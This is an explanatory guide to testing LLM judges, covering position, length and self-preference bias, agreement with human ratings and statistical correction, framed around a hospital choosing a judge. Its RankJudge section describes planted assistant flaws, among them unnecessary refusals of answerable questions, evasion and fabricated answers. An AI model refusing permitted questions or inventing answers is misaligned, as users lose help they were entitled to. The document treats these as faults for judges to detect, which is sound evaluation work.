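The simplest rule is to record a tie when swapping the order of the completions flips the verdict. Soumik found that this raised all five judges' agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on a sample from MT-Bench, but lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points on a sample from LLMBar, the set of pairs designed to mislead judges. MT-Bench includes pairs that people labelled as ties, whereas every pair in LLMBar has a right answer, so each tie there counts as an error.

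The rule therefore works for a developer who can accept "no clear difference" as an answer. If the hospital has to pick one explanation, it can average the judge's probabilities over the two orders and choose the explanation with the higher average.

Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent the flips by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it write an analysis of both summaries before comparing them on each criterion. Together, these changes cut the share of inconsistent verdicts by 44 to 65%, depending on the judge and layout. The "equal" option alone was unreliable, and it made six of the eight combinations less consistent when the judge gave one overall verdict.

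Much of the improvement came from judges answering "equal" instead of picking a winner. With both changes, they answered "equal" in both orders on 51 to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29%. The median rate of inconsistent verdicts was 10.3% for coherence and 42.7% for informativeness, which resembles relevance because it concerns which important facts a summary keeps. The coherence rate was low partly because the judges often called the summaries equal. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether people would also have called them equal.

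### Length bias

People often prefer longer completions, which often contain more useful information. A model trained on human preferences can learn to favor length itself, even when the extra text is padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which reward models gave longer responses higher scores even when the extra text did not make the responses more helpful.

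By 2026, length bias seemed to have almost disappeared. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between the two completions with the judge's verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast their results with studies from around 2023 that attributed 20 to 40% of the variation in verdicts to style and length.

The correlation between length and verdict depends on how the length difference was calculated, because each pair appeared in both orders. Suppose a judge always picks a completion that is 100 words longer than its rival. In the first order, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is "first". After the swap, the difference should be −100 and the verdict "second", so both results show a preference for length. But if the program keeps the original +100 after the swap, the two results cancel out and the correlation is zero, even though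 the judge always chose the longer text.

Norman and colleagues do not say how they coded the swapped pairs, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether this happened. There are two reasons to suspect it did. First, the judges agree with people on most MT-Bench pairs, and if people there prefer longer answers, as they often do, an accurate judge's choices should correlate somewhat with length. Second, the reported correlations are smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs, unrelated numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. The 21 results are not independent, because all the judges read the same texts, but the near-zero correlations are still only weak evidence that length bias has gone.

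Soumik made a similar mistake in an earlier analysis, counting wins for a place as wins for length, and later corrected it. The corrected experiment is a better test. It paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, which a model had expanded without adding new facts. The length bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

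| Judge | Length bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |

With 50 pairs, the last two results could easily be chance, but the first two are too large for that. The same judges did well when length was useful. They chose a full answer over a copy cut to about 40% of its length in 88 to 100% of cases.

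Length also mattered in the news summaries. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57%. The 74% figure does not measure bias alone, since an extra 14 words can hold another important fact.

To separate bias from reasonable taste, a team needs human choices. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) divides the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer and compares the judge's accuracy in the two groups:

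length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer answer − accuracy when they prefer the shorter one

If the hospital's judge is right on 90% of the pairs in which patients found the longer explanation clearer and on 70% of the pairs in which they found the shorter one clearer, its length bias is 20 percentage points. A judge that shared the patients' preference for detail but had no length bias of its own would be equally accurate in both groups.

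The best remedy for length bias depends on whether the texts can change. Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words in each summary and sent it back to its writer until the length was within 10% of the target. This works for comparing summarisers, although rewriting can alter the content. To rank existing completions, which must stay as they are, the developer can instead compare texts of similar length or use a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the effect of length on the judge's choices and removes it. This adjustment can overcorrect if the longer completions really are better.

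### Self-preference

A judge that often prefers its own completions may be biased, or its completions may be better. If the hospital's judge prefers its own explanations in 65% of pairs and patients prefer them in 63%, there is little sign of bias. If patients prefer them in only 45%, the gap suggests bias, and the hospital should use a different judge.

Questions with checkable answers allow a stricter test, because researchers can look only at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that even this can mislead. A model tends to answer wrongly on questions it finds hard, and it would probably judge other models' answers to those questions badly too. The paper therefore adds a baseline:

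self-preference = how often the judge favours its own wrong answer − how often it favours a wrong answer from a similar model

If a judge favours its own wrong answers 30% of the time and a similar model's wrong answers 28% of the time, self-preference can explain only the 2-point difference.

Labels that say who produced an answer can bias a judge by themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models rate selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not reveal who had made them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. Removing authors' names from the prompt is therefore an easy precaution.

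A blind prompt does not hide style, and a judge may also favour models related to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but does not guarantee neutrality. In Han and Kim's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's systems, which is a strong bias but not self-preference. On the news summaries, Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign that GPT-OSS-120B favoured its own work more than the other three judges did.

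### When a judge marks a test it wrote

Self-preference can also distort tests of judges. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair contains a single planted flaw, such as an evasive or disorganised answer. The judge has to name the better conversation, find the flawed turn and identify the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations and came second among 21 judges.

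The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new set, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so GPT-5.5 never had to choose between its own text and another model's. The result shows that a judge had an advantage when it looked for flaws it had planted itself. Perhaps a model writes evasive answers with the same features that it looks for when it judges them.

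The changes in rank also exaggerate the effect somewhat. In the first ranking, the judges from 3rd to 9th place were within 93 points of each other, while all 21 spanned nearly 1,200, so a modest drop in score could move a judge down several places. The second set also had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first. Even so, a team that uses a model to write its test texts should leave that model out of the comparison or use a second author as a check.

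### Do judges prefer predictable writing?

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A judge may favour text that it can easily predict, which usually includes its own writing. If training makes a model both write more predictably and favour predictable writing, a model that learned to write more originally might get lower scores.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. They followed each family from its untuned base model through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. At every stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers measured predictability by the average surprise per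 token:

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

n is the number of tokens in the story, and p is the probability a separate model assigned to each token. A lower value means a more predictable story.

Training made the writing more predictable, lowering surprise by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25% for Zephyr. But when the question was which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the study tests a possible cause of self-preference rather than self-preference itself.

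The more worrying result came from a check on whether the judges could do the task at all. The researchers paired each story with a copy of itself in which the words were in random order. The table shows how often the judge chose the real story:

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
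| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fully trained | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judge mostly chose whichever text came first. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think Zephyr took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. These are small models, and larger ones may not do this. Still, scrambling a few texts is a quick way to check that a judge understands what a criterion means.

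A second check, on relevance, had the judges compare a story written for the prompt with one written for a different prompt. When asked which was better, they chose the one written for the prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. A team using a small judge should therefore ask about relevance directly and not assume that asking which story is better will cover it.

Training also strengthened some ordinary biases. When the question was about creativity, both families favored longer stories more strongly after training. The average difference between OLMo-2's answers in the two orders rose from 15 to 37 percentage points.

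### Altering texts on purpose

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, an American research institute, that automates several of these tests. The tool uses a language model to alter texts, then compares the judge's scores with the expected ones. Alterations such as a paraphrase or extra blank lines should leave the score unchanged, while others, such as a rewrite that breaks the rubric, should change it.

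The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average share of scores that matched the expected score for two of their datasets. One contains school essays marked from 1 to 6. The other, FORTRESS, contains responses that a judge mostly marks as safe or unsafe.

| Alteration | Should the score change? | Essays | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
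| None (exact copy) | No | 37.5% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | No | 35.0–52.5% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Longer version, same content | No | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version, same content | No | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rewrite that reverses the verdict | Yes | Not tested | 50.0% |

The essay results do not support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that judges are more sensitive to formatting than to changes of wording. The judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of exact copies, and did about as well on the reformatted essays. These low match rates mostly reflect the judges' disagreement with the expected scores before any alteration. Each test used only about ten texts, so one text can move a judge's result by ten percentage points. To isolate the effect of an alteration, a team should compare the judge's score for the altered text with its own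 score for the original, and include exact copies to measure random variation.

Stronger evidence on formatting comes from Soumik, who gave the same five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Some preference might be justified, because headings can make a text clearer. But on 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. More generally, text can please a judge without being good. A team can avoid the formatting problem by converting all completions to plain text before judging, unless it wants to assess layout.

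## Checking the judge against human ratings

Swap tests and altered texts can expose a faulty judge without human ratings. But a judge can pass all these tests and still rank texts for clarity differently from the people who will read them, so the hospital also has to compare its judge's rankings with patients' ratings.

### Drawing the sample and collecting ratings

The hospital should draw its test items at random from the texts the judge will assess. If the judge will compare similar versions of one explanation, the sample should consist of such pairs. Pairs of one excellent and one very poor text would overstate the judge's accuracy, because almost any judge gets those right.

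Several people then rate each item separately, using the judge's rubric and without seeing its verdicts. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose models, mostly on detecting harmful or otherwise unwanted content, but only one person labelled the 534 items. When a judge disagreed with that person, they could not tell whether a second person would have disagreed too. Having a single rater is a bigger problem for clarity, because people often differ on it.

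For a fair comparison, the next step is to measure two averages: how often two raters agree with each other, and how often the judge agrees with a single rater. If patients agree with one another on 78% of pairs and the judge agrees with a patient on 76%, the judge can stand in for a patient almost as well as another patient could. If patients agreed on 95% of pairs, 76% would be a poor result.

If the hospital's judge gives scores, a table of the average human score for each judge score would also show whether the judge's scores distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores formed only three distinct groups when compared with human scores: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. If the hospital's judge behaves this way, an answer it scores 9 is no better than one it scores 7.

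Finally, a prompt should be tested on different items from those used to choose it. Suppose the hospital tries ten prompts that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring prompt on 200 items will get about 84% by luck. On new items, it would score about 80%.

### How much 200 items can show

If a judge agrees with the majority of raters on a share p of n items, the 95% margin of error is about

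margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80% agreement on 200 items, the 95% margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes 800 items. The margin for kappa is the agreement margin divided by 1 − pₑ, where pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If pₑ is 0.5, the judge's kappa is 0.6 ± 0.11.

A sample of 200 items is enough to reject a bad judge but often too small to choose between two good ones. Suppose judge A is right on 160 items and judge B on 150. Both are right on 140, so A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 10. A leads by 5 points, but the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

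The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 pairs come from only 20 patient questions, ten per question, a judge that misinterprets one question may get several of that question's pairs wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same question, the formula used earlier for panels of judges gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent pairs per question. The whole sample is then equivalent to about 71 independent pairs, and the margin grows to 9 points. Collecting one or two pairs from each of many questions is better.

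For numerical scores, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* uses the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, to derive a limit on how many human annotations a team needs.

### Raw agreement and kappa on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with the labels in MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives results for seven of the judges, with their ranks in brackets.

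| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
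| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement of about 85% goes with a kappa of about 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because the benchmark has three balanced labels: first completion, second completion and tie. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, that would give

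κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported kappa is 0.51. If this were just the 84.9% agreement corrected for chance, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which is impossible with three balanced labels.

The ties that raw agreement leaves out probably account for the rest. Norman and colleagues do not say explicitly that kappa includes ties, but the numbers are consistent with it. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on 67% of all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. RewardBench has no ties, and the right answer is equally likely to be in either position, so chance agreement is 50%. Gemini's raw agreement of 95.6% should then give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

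The 85% on MT-Bench is how often the judge picks the same winner as human raters when they preferred one answer, while the kappa also counts whether it identifies ties. A hospital that has to choose one explanation may care mainly about the 85% figure. It should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same items and report ties separately.

The rankings change a great deal from one benchmark to the next, but some of the changes mean little. On MT-Bench, the kappas of the judges from 5th to 17th place are within 0.035 of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 0.03. MiniMax M2.7's rise from 17th to 5th is partly due to these small differences. Llama 3.3 70B's fall to 20th on JudgeBench is more meaningful, because its kappa there is 0.59 below the best. That is a good reason not to use Llama to check facts, but it is weak evidence about whether Llama can judge clarity.

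Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature zero, with stored answers switched off so that each run is new.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness.
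5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These are sensible minimum checks, although a position bias above 0.10 is a problem at any level of repeatability. A judge could pass all five without anyone comparing its judgments with people's on the texts it will assess, which is a larger gap. For the hospital, 200 explanations rated by patients would be more informative than a second public benchmark.

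### When more than one rating is reasonable

A patient who finds an explanation clear apart from one medical term could reasonably rate it either "clear" or "unclear" if those are the only options. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing raters to choose in such cases can lead a team to pick the wrong judge.

Suppose patients rate 100 explanations as clear or unclear. For 60 of them only "clear" is reasonable, for 10 only "unclear" is, and for the other 30 either is. Patients have to choose one label, and they call all 30 ambiguous explanations clear. Judge X sorts the explanations into these three groups correctly, but when forced to choose it calls the ambiguous ones unclear, so it agrees with the patients on only 70. Judge Y calls the ambiguous ones clear, as the patients do, but mislabels 5 of the definitely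 clear explanations and 5 of the definitely unclear ones, so it agrees with the patients on 90. Y also has the higher kappa, 0.44 compared with 0.29, even though it mislabels half of the definitely unclear explanations and X makes no mistakes on the definite cases.

Adding more raters would not show which answers they consider reasonable, because a forced choice records only the answer they pick. If half the raters choose "clear", that half may find only "clear" reasonable, or all the raters may find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal what raters consider reasonable only if the instructions cover every case where more than one answer is reasonable.

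Their alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. For each text, the team calculates the share of people who selected each answer, does the same for repeated runs of the judge, and adds up the squared differences. If 80% of people accept "clear" and 50% accept "unclear", while the judge's figures are 90% and 20%, the error for that text is

(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.10

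The judge with the lowest average error is the best match.

The researchers compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks for qualities such as relevance, coherence and toxicity. On the toxicity task, the usual forced-choice comparison ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the comparison instead used the answers raters would consider reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which texts to block were 30% less consistent with people's. On SummEval's fluency ratings, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

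These results depend on an assumption about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, because the people who rated the original texts had made forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for this. The results show how badly forced choices can mislead, but we don't know how often they do so in practice.

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do in doubtful cases. The hospital could add the option "clear to some readers only" and tell both the patients and the judge when to use it. If it cannot write such a rule, it can ask raters to select every answer they find reasonable, although this takes them more effort. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and all reasonable answers on a small sample. In the tests, 100 items with both worked almost as well as full information for every item.

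If forced choices are all a team has, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of answers instead of only the most common one. For each text, with h as the share of people who chose an answer and j as the share of the judge's runs that did, they calculate

difference = Σ h × log(h / j)

This penalises a judge heavily for almost never giving an answer that many people chose.

### Using a few human ratings to correct the judge

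Even an imperfect judge can help to estimate an average. Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its chatbot's explanations are clear. The judge marks 5,000 explanations and calls 82% of them clear. That figure has a margin of error of only one point, but it measures the judge's opinion. The hospital therefore has patients and the judge both rate another 200, drawn at random from the same source:

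| | Patients: clear | Patients: unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: clear | 136 | 24 |
| Judge: unclear | 4 | 36 |

Patients call 70% of this sample clear and the judge calls 80% clear, so the judge is 10 points too generous. The correction subtracts that error from the large sample:

corrected average = judge's average on the large sample + (people's average − judge's average on the small sample)

= 82% + (70% − 80%) = 72%

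The method is called prediction-powered inference. The corrected figure has a margin of 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 for the patients' ratings alone. A weighted average with the best weights, 0.72 for the corrected figure and 0.28 for the patients' figure, gives 71.4% with a margin of 4.9 points. Patients alone would have had to rate about 340 explanations to match that margin.

Another approach uses the judge's two error rates to estimate the share of texts that are clear. In the table, the judge passes 97% of the texts that patients find clear and 40% of those they find unclear. It passed 82% of all explanations, which is what these rates would produce if 73.5% of the explanations were clear. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such rates in its estimates and lets them differ between groups of texts.

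The correction works only for the average it was calculated for. It does not show which of the 5,000 explanations the judge got wrong. The hospital also cannot reuse the 10-point correction for a different chatbot. Each chatbot needs its own sample of human ratings, because the judge may overrate one chatbot's style and underrate another's.

### The limit on what a judge can save

How many human ratings can a judge replace? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for the best correction method the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. With any number of judge labels, each human rating can be worth at most

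1 / (1 − ρ²)

ratings. In the hospital's example, ρ² is 0.43, so 200 patient ratings can never be worth more than 350, even if the judge marks a million explanations.

Their main theorem concerns systems that are better at their task than the judge is at judging. Let b be the share of the system's outputs that people approve, and a the share on which the judge agrees with people. Then

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

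and each human rating is worth at most two.

Suppose a very good chatbot writes 1,000 explanations, 100 of them unclear, and the judge is right about 90% of the 1,000. If its 100 errors are 50 unclear explanations it misses and 50 clear ones it rejects, half of its rejections are mistakes. Adding its verdicts to 200 human ratings is then only as useful as having about 250 human ratings. If it instead finds all 100 unclear explanations and wrongly rejects 100 clear ones, the same 200 ratings are worth about 360. As a system improves, its faults become rarer and harder to distinguish from the judge's errors.

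The theorem assumes that every label is yes or no, people rate a random sample, and the estimate is free of systematic error. It covers any correction method that treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit also applies to other cheap labels, such as those from badly instructed crowd workers.

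This result rules out using a judge to replace most human ratings of a system that outperforms the judge. It does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. The result also does not cover most pairwise comparisons of models, because a model that wins 70% of its comparisons has a b of 0.7, and a judge may well agree with people more often than that.

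The gains can still be small where the theorem does not apply. When Dorner and colleagues combined human ratings with GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, each human rating was worth less than two ratings used alone for all six models, although some came close. On the knowledge test MMLU, the value exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dividing the texts into groups and sampling from each group separately for human rating also rarely raised the value above two.

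Without human correction, a judge's scores can be badly biased even when its agreement with people is high. A judge that agrees with people 86% of the time can overrate or underrate a chatbot by up to 14 points if all its mistakes are in the same direction. In the worst case, it overrates one chatbot and underrates another, and could rank them in the wrong order even when their true averages differ by almost 28 points. Real errors usually cancel out to some extent, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much.

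### Testing whether the judge is useful

The best test of a judge depends on its use. If the hospital uses the judge to filter explanations, the hospital should look at the ones the judge keeps. The judge kept 160 of the 200 explanations in the sample, and patients found 136 of those clear, or 85%, compared with 70% before filtering. It rejected only 4 of the 140 clear explanations.

If the judge will pick the best of several completions, people should rate all the completions for a sample of prompts. The share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves is

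(score of the judge's choice − average score) / (best score − average score)

If four explanations average 3.2, the best scores 4.4 and the judge's choice scores 3.8, the judge has achieved half of the possible improvement over the average. Landesberg's results showed that a judge can have a respectable overall correlation and do much worse on this measure.

In training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 0-to-10 scores led to better models than true-or-false verdicts most consistently when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Its scores did so in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. Many of the differences were small. On one medical test, the result rose from 0.158 to 0.164, well within the variation between runs.

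In other comparisons, the more accurate judging method also tended to produce better trained models. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately, accuracy fell in 7 of 8 settings, and the trained models did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. When the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, the trained models did best in 12 of 16 settings, and accuracy was highest in 5 of 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a bad explanation first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

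A judge's reliability may also vary by task. The same two judges improved results in every test when choosing among complete answers, but were less reliable with unfinished ones. In a method called beam search, the judge repeatedly scores partial answers and the model continues only the most promising. On scientific questions, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8, depending on the judge and the amount of computation. On medical questions, it raised the same model's score from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. Using the judge's comments to revise a finished answer raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

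Accuracy in these tests meant agreement with a majority vote of three larger models, so neither that standard nor the final grades came from people.

### Trusting a single verdict

Average agreement with human ratings doesn't show whether the hospital can trust the judge's verdict on the explanation it is about to send. A first check is to run the judge again on the same explanation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected ten scores for each response with some randomness, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score.

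A unanimous panel is not proof either. In one case from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred the first completion while the human voter preferred the second. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score to detect such cases without human labels. It uses three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole has no clear preference (u).
- Individual judges are uncertain, or their confidence does not fit what the other judges' answers would predict (c).
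- The answers change when the completions swap places or the rubric wording changes (s).

The method turns each sign into a percentile by comparing the item with a reference set, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of 0.79. One extreme signal can be enough to make the risk high. In the unanimous case, u and c were moderate, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the judges' answers were so sensitive to order that the risk was 0.97.

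On Chatbot Arena, the majority of a 17-judge panel disagreed with the human label on 34.3% of items. It disagreed on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores, so it must have disagreed on about 49% of the other half, which is no better than chance. With a simpler measure that uses only the panel's average probability, the disagreement rate in the safest half was 22.9%. The simpler measure therefore gives most of the benefit of the full method, which needs the judges' output probabilities and a statistical model fitted to half the data.

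The score worked better on questions with a correct answer. On MMLU, errors fell from 23.0% overall to 6.2% in the safest half. The difference may be partly because some of the panel's "errors" on Chatbot Arena are reasonable differences of taste from the human labels.

Ba and colleagues also looked at items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. Their score ranked the errors on these items better than four simpler measures did on all five datasets, although the results on the two smallest were uncertain. The score can still miss an error that every judge makes confidently and repeats when the order and wording change.

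A risk score only ranks verdicts, so the hospital still needs patients to check a sample of those below a chosen cut-off to estimate how many are wrong. If patients disagree with 10 of 100 verdicts chosen at random from this low-risk group, the group's true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%.

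## Choosing between open-weight and closed judges

With 200 explanations rated by patients, the hospital can test any judge. It still has to decide which models to test, and to find out whether an open-weight model run on its own machines judges as well as a closed model it has to pay to use.

In general ability, open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The gap may depend on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis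 of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Most tests of judges are public, so they could make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

A model's general ability only roughly predicts how well it judges. In Han and Kim's comparison, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched voters' rankings better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. The best open model is also not always cheaper than closed ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

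### Finding one planted flaw

RankJudge, the test by Tang and colleagues in which judges look for a planted flaw, allows a detailed comparison of open and closed judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. In each pair, one conversation is sound and the other has a single flaw in a single turn. There are seven kinds of flaw:

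| Flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a question that the document answers | 140 |
| Evasion | Talks around the question without giving the key fact | 108 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document does not contain | 104 |
| No clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 103 |
| Self-contradiction | Quietly contradicts an earlier turn | 88 |
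| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule that the user set earlier | 79 |
| Disorganised answer | Gives the right content but buries the main point | 30 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, but both put the assistant in the same difficult situation. For example, when the flaw is a fabricated answer, the users in both conversations ask something the document does not cover, and in the sound conversation the assistant admits that it does not know. If only the flawed conversation had an unanswerable question, a judge could identify it by looking for that question.

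Automatic checks then removed pairs in which the flaw was missing, appeared in the wrong turn or came with other errors, which left 821 of 1,200. Tang and colleagues dropped another 118 because every judge got the same result on them, so they were no help in comparing judges. They removed 17 more after checking a sample by hand. Finally, they cut the hardest 5%, where mislabelled pairs were most common, leaving 652.

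A judge earns credit for a pair only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. Someone guessing at random would get the conversation and the kind of flaw right once in 14 tries, and would also have to guess the turn.

Disorganised answers come closest to testing clarity and coherence. In one pair, a user wrongly believes that a paper's main contribution was a new training algorithm. Both assistants make the same three corrections. The sound one begins by saying that the paper never claimed the algorithm as new. The flawed one opens with a learning rate and a test score, and doesn't reach the point the user needs until its second sentence.

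Muddled writing was one of the two hardest flaws for judges to identify, while refusals and fabricated answers were the easiest. It was also the hardest to produce. Of 174 attempts, 130 failed a check that the flaw appeared in the right place, mostly because the answer meant to be muddled was still clear. Only 30 pairs were left, so the test gives much less evidence about clarity than about refusals.

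### Which judges found the flaws

Tang and colleagues rated the 21 judges with a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge competes against the pairs of conversations. A judge wins if it earns the credit, and the pair wins if it does not. The ratings use the same scale as chess ratings:

P(judge j gets pair q right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_q − R_j) / 400))

Here R_j is the judge's rating and R_q is the difficulty of the pair. The table gives ratings for 12 of the judges. The last column applies the formula to a disorganised answer of typical difficulty (R_q = 1475). These percentages are calculated from each judge's overall rating, so its actual results on disorganised answers could differ.

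| Judge | Type | Rating, with 95% margin | Predicted success on a typical disorganised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 1959 ± 80 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 1867 ± 65 | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 1724 ± 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 1713 ± 54 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 1706 ± 49 | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 1695 ± 47 | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 1637 ± 47 | 72% |
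| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 1631 ± 54 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 1510 ± 43 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 1307 ± 43 | 28% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 867 ± 42 | 3% |
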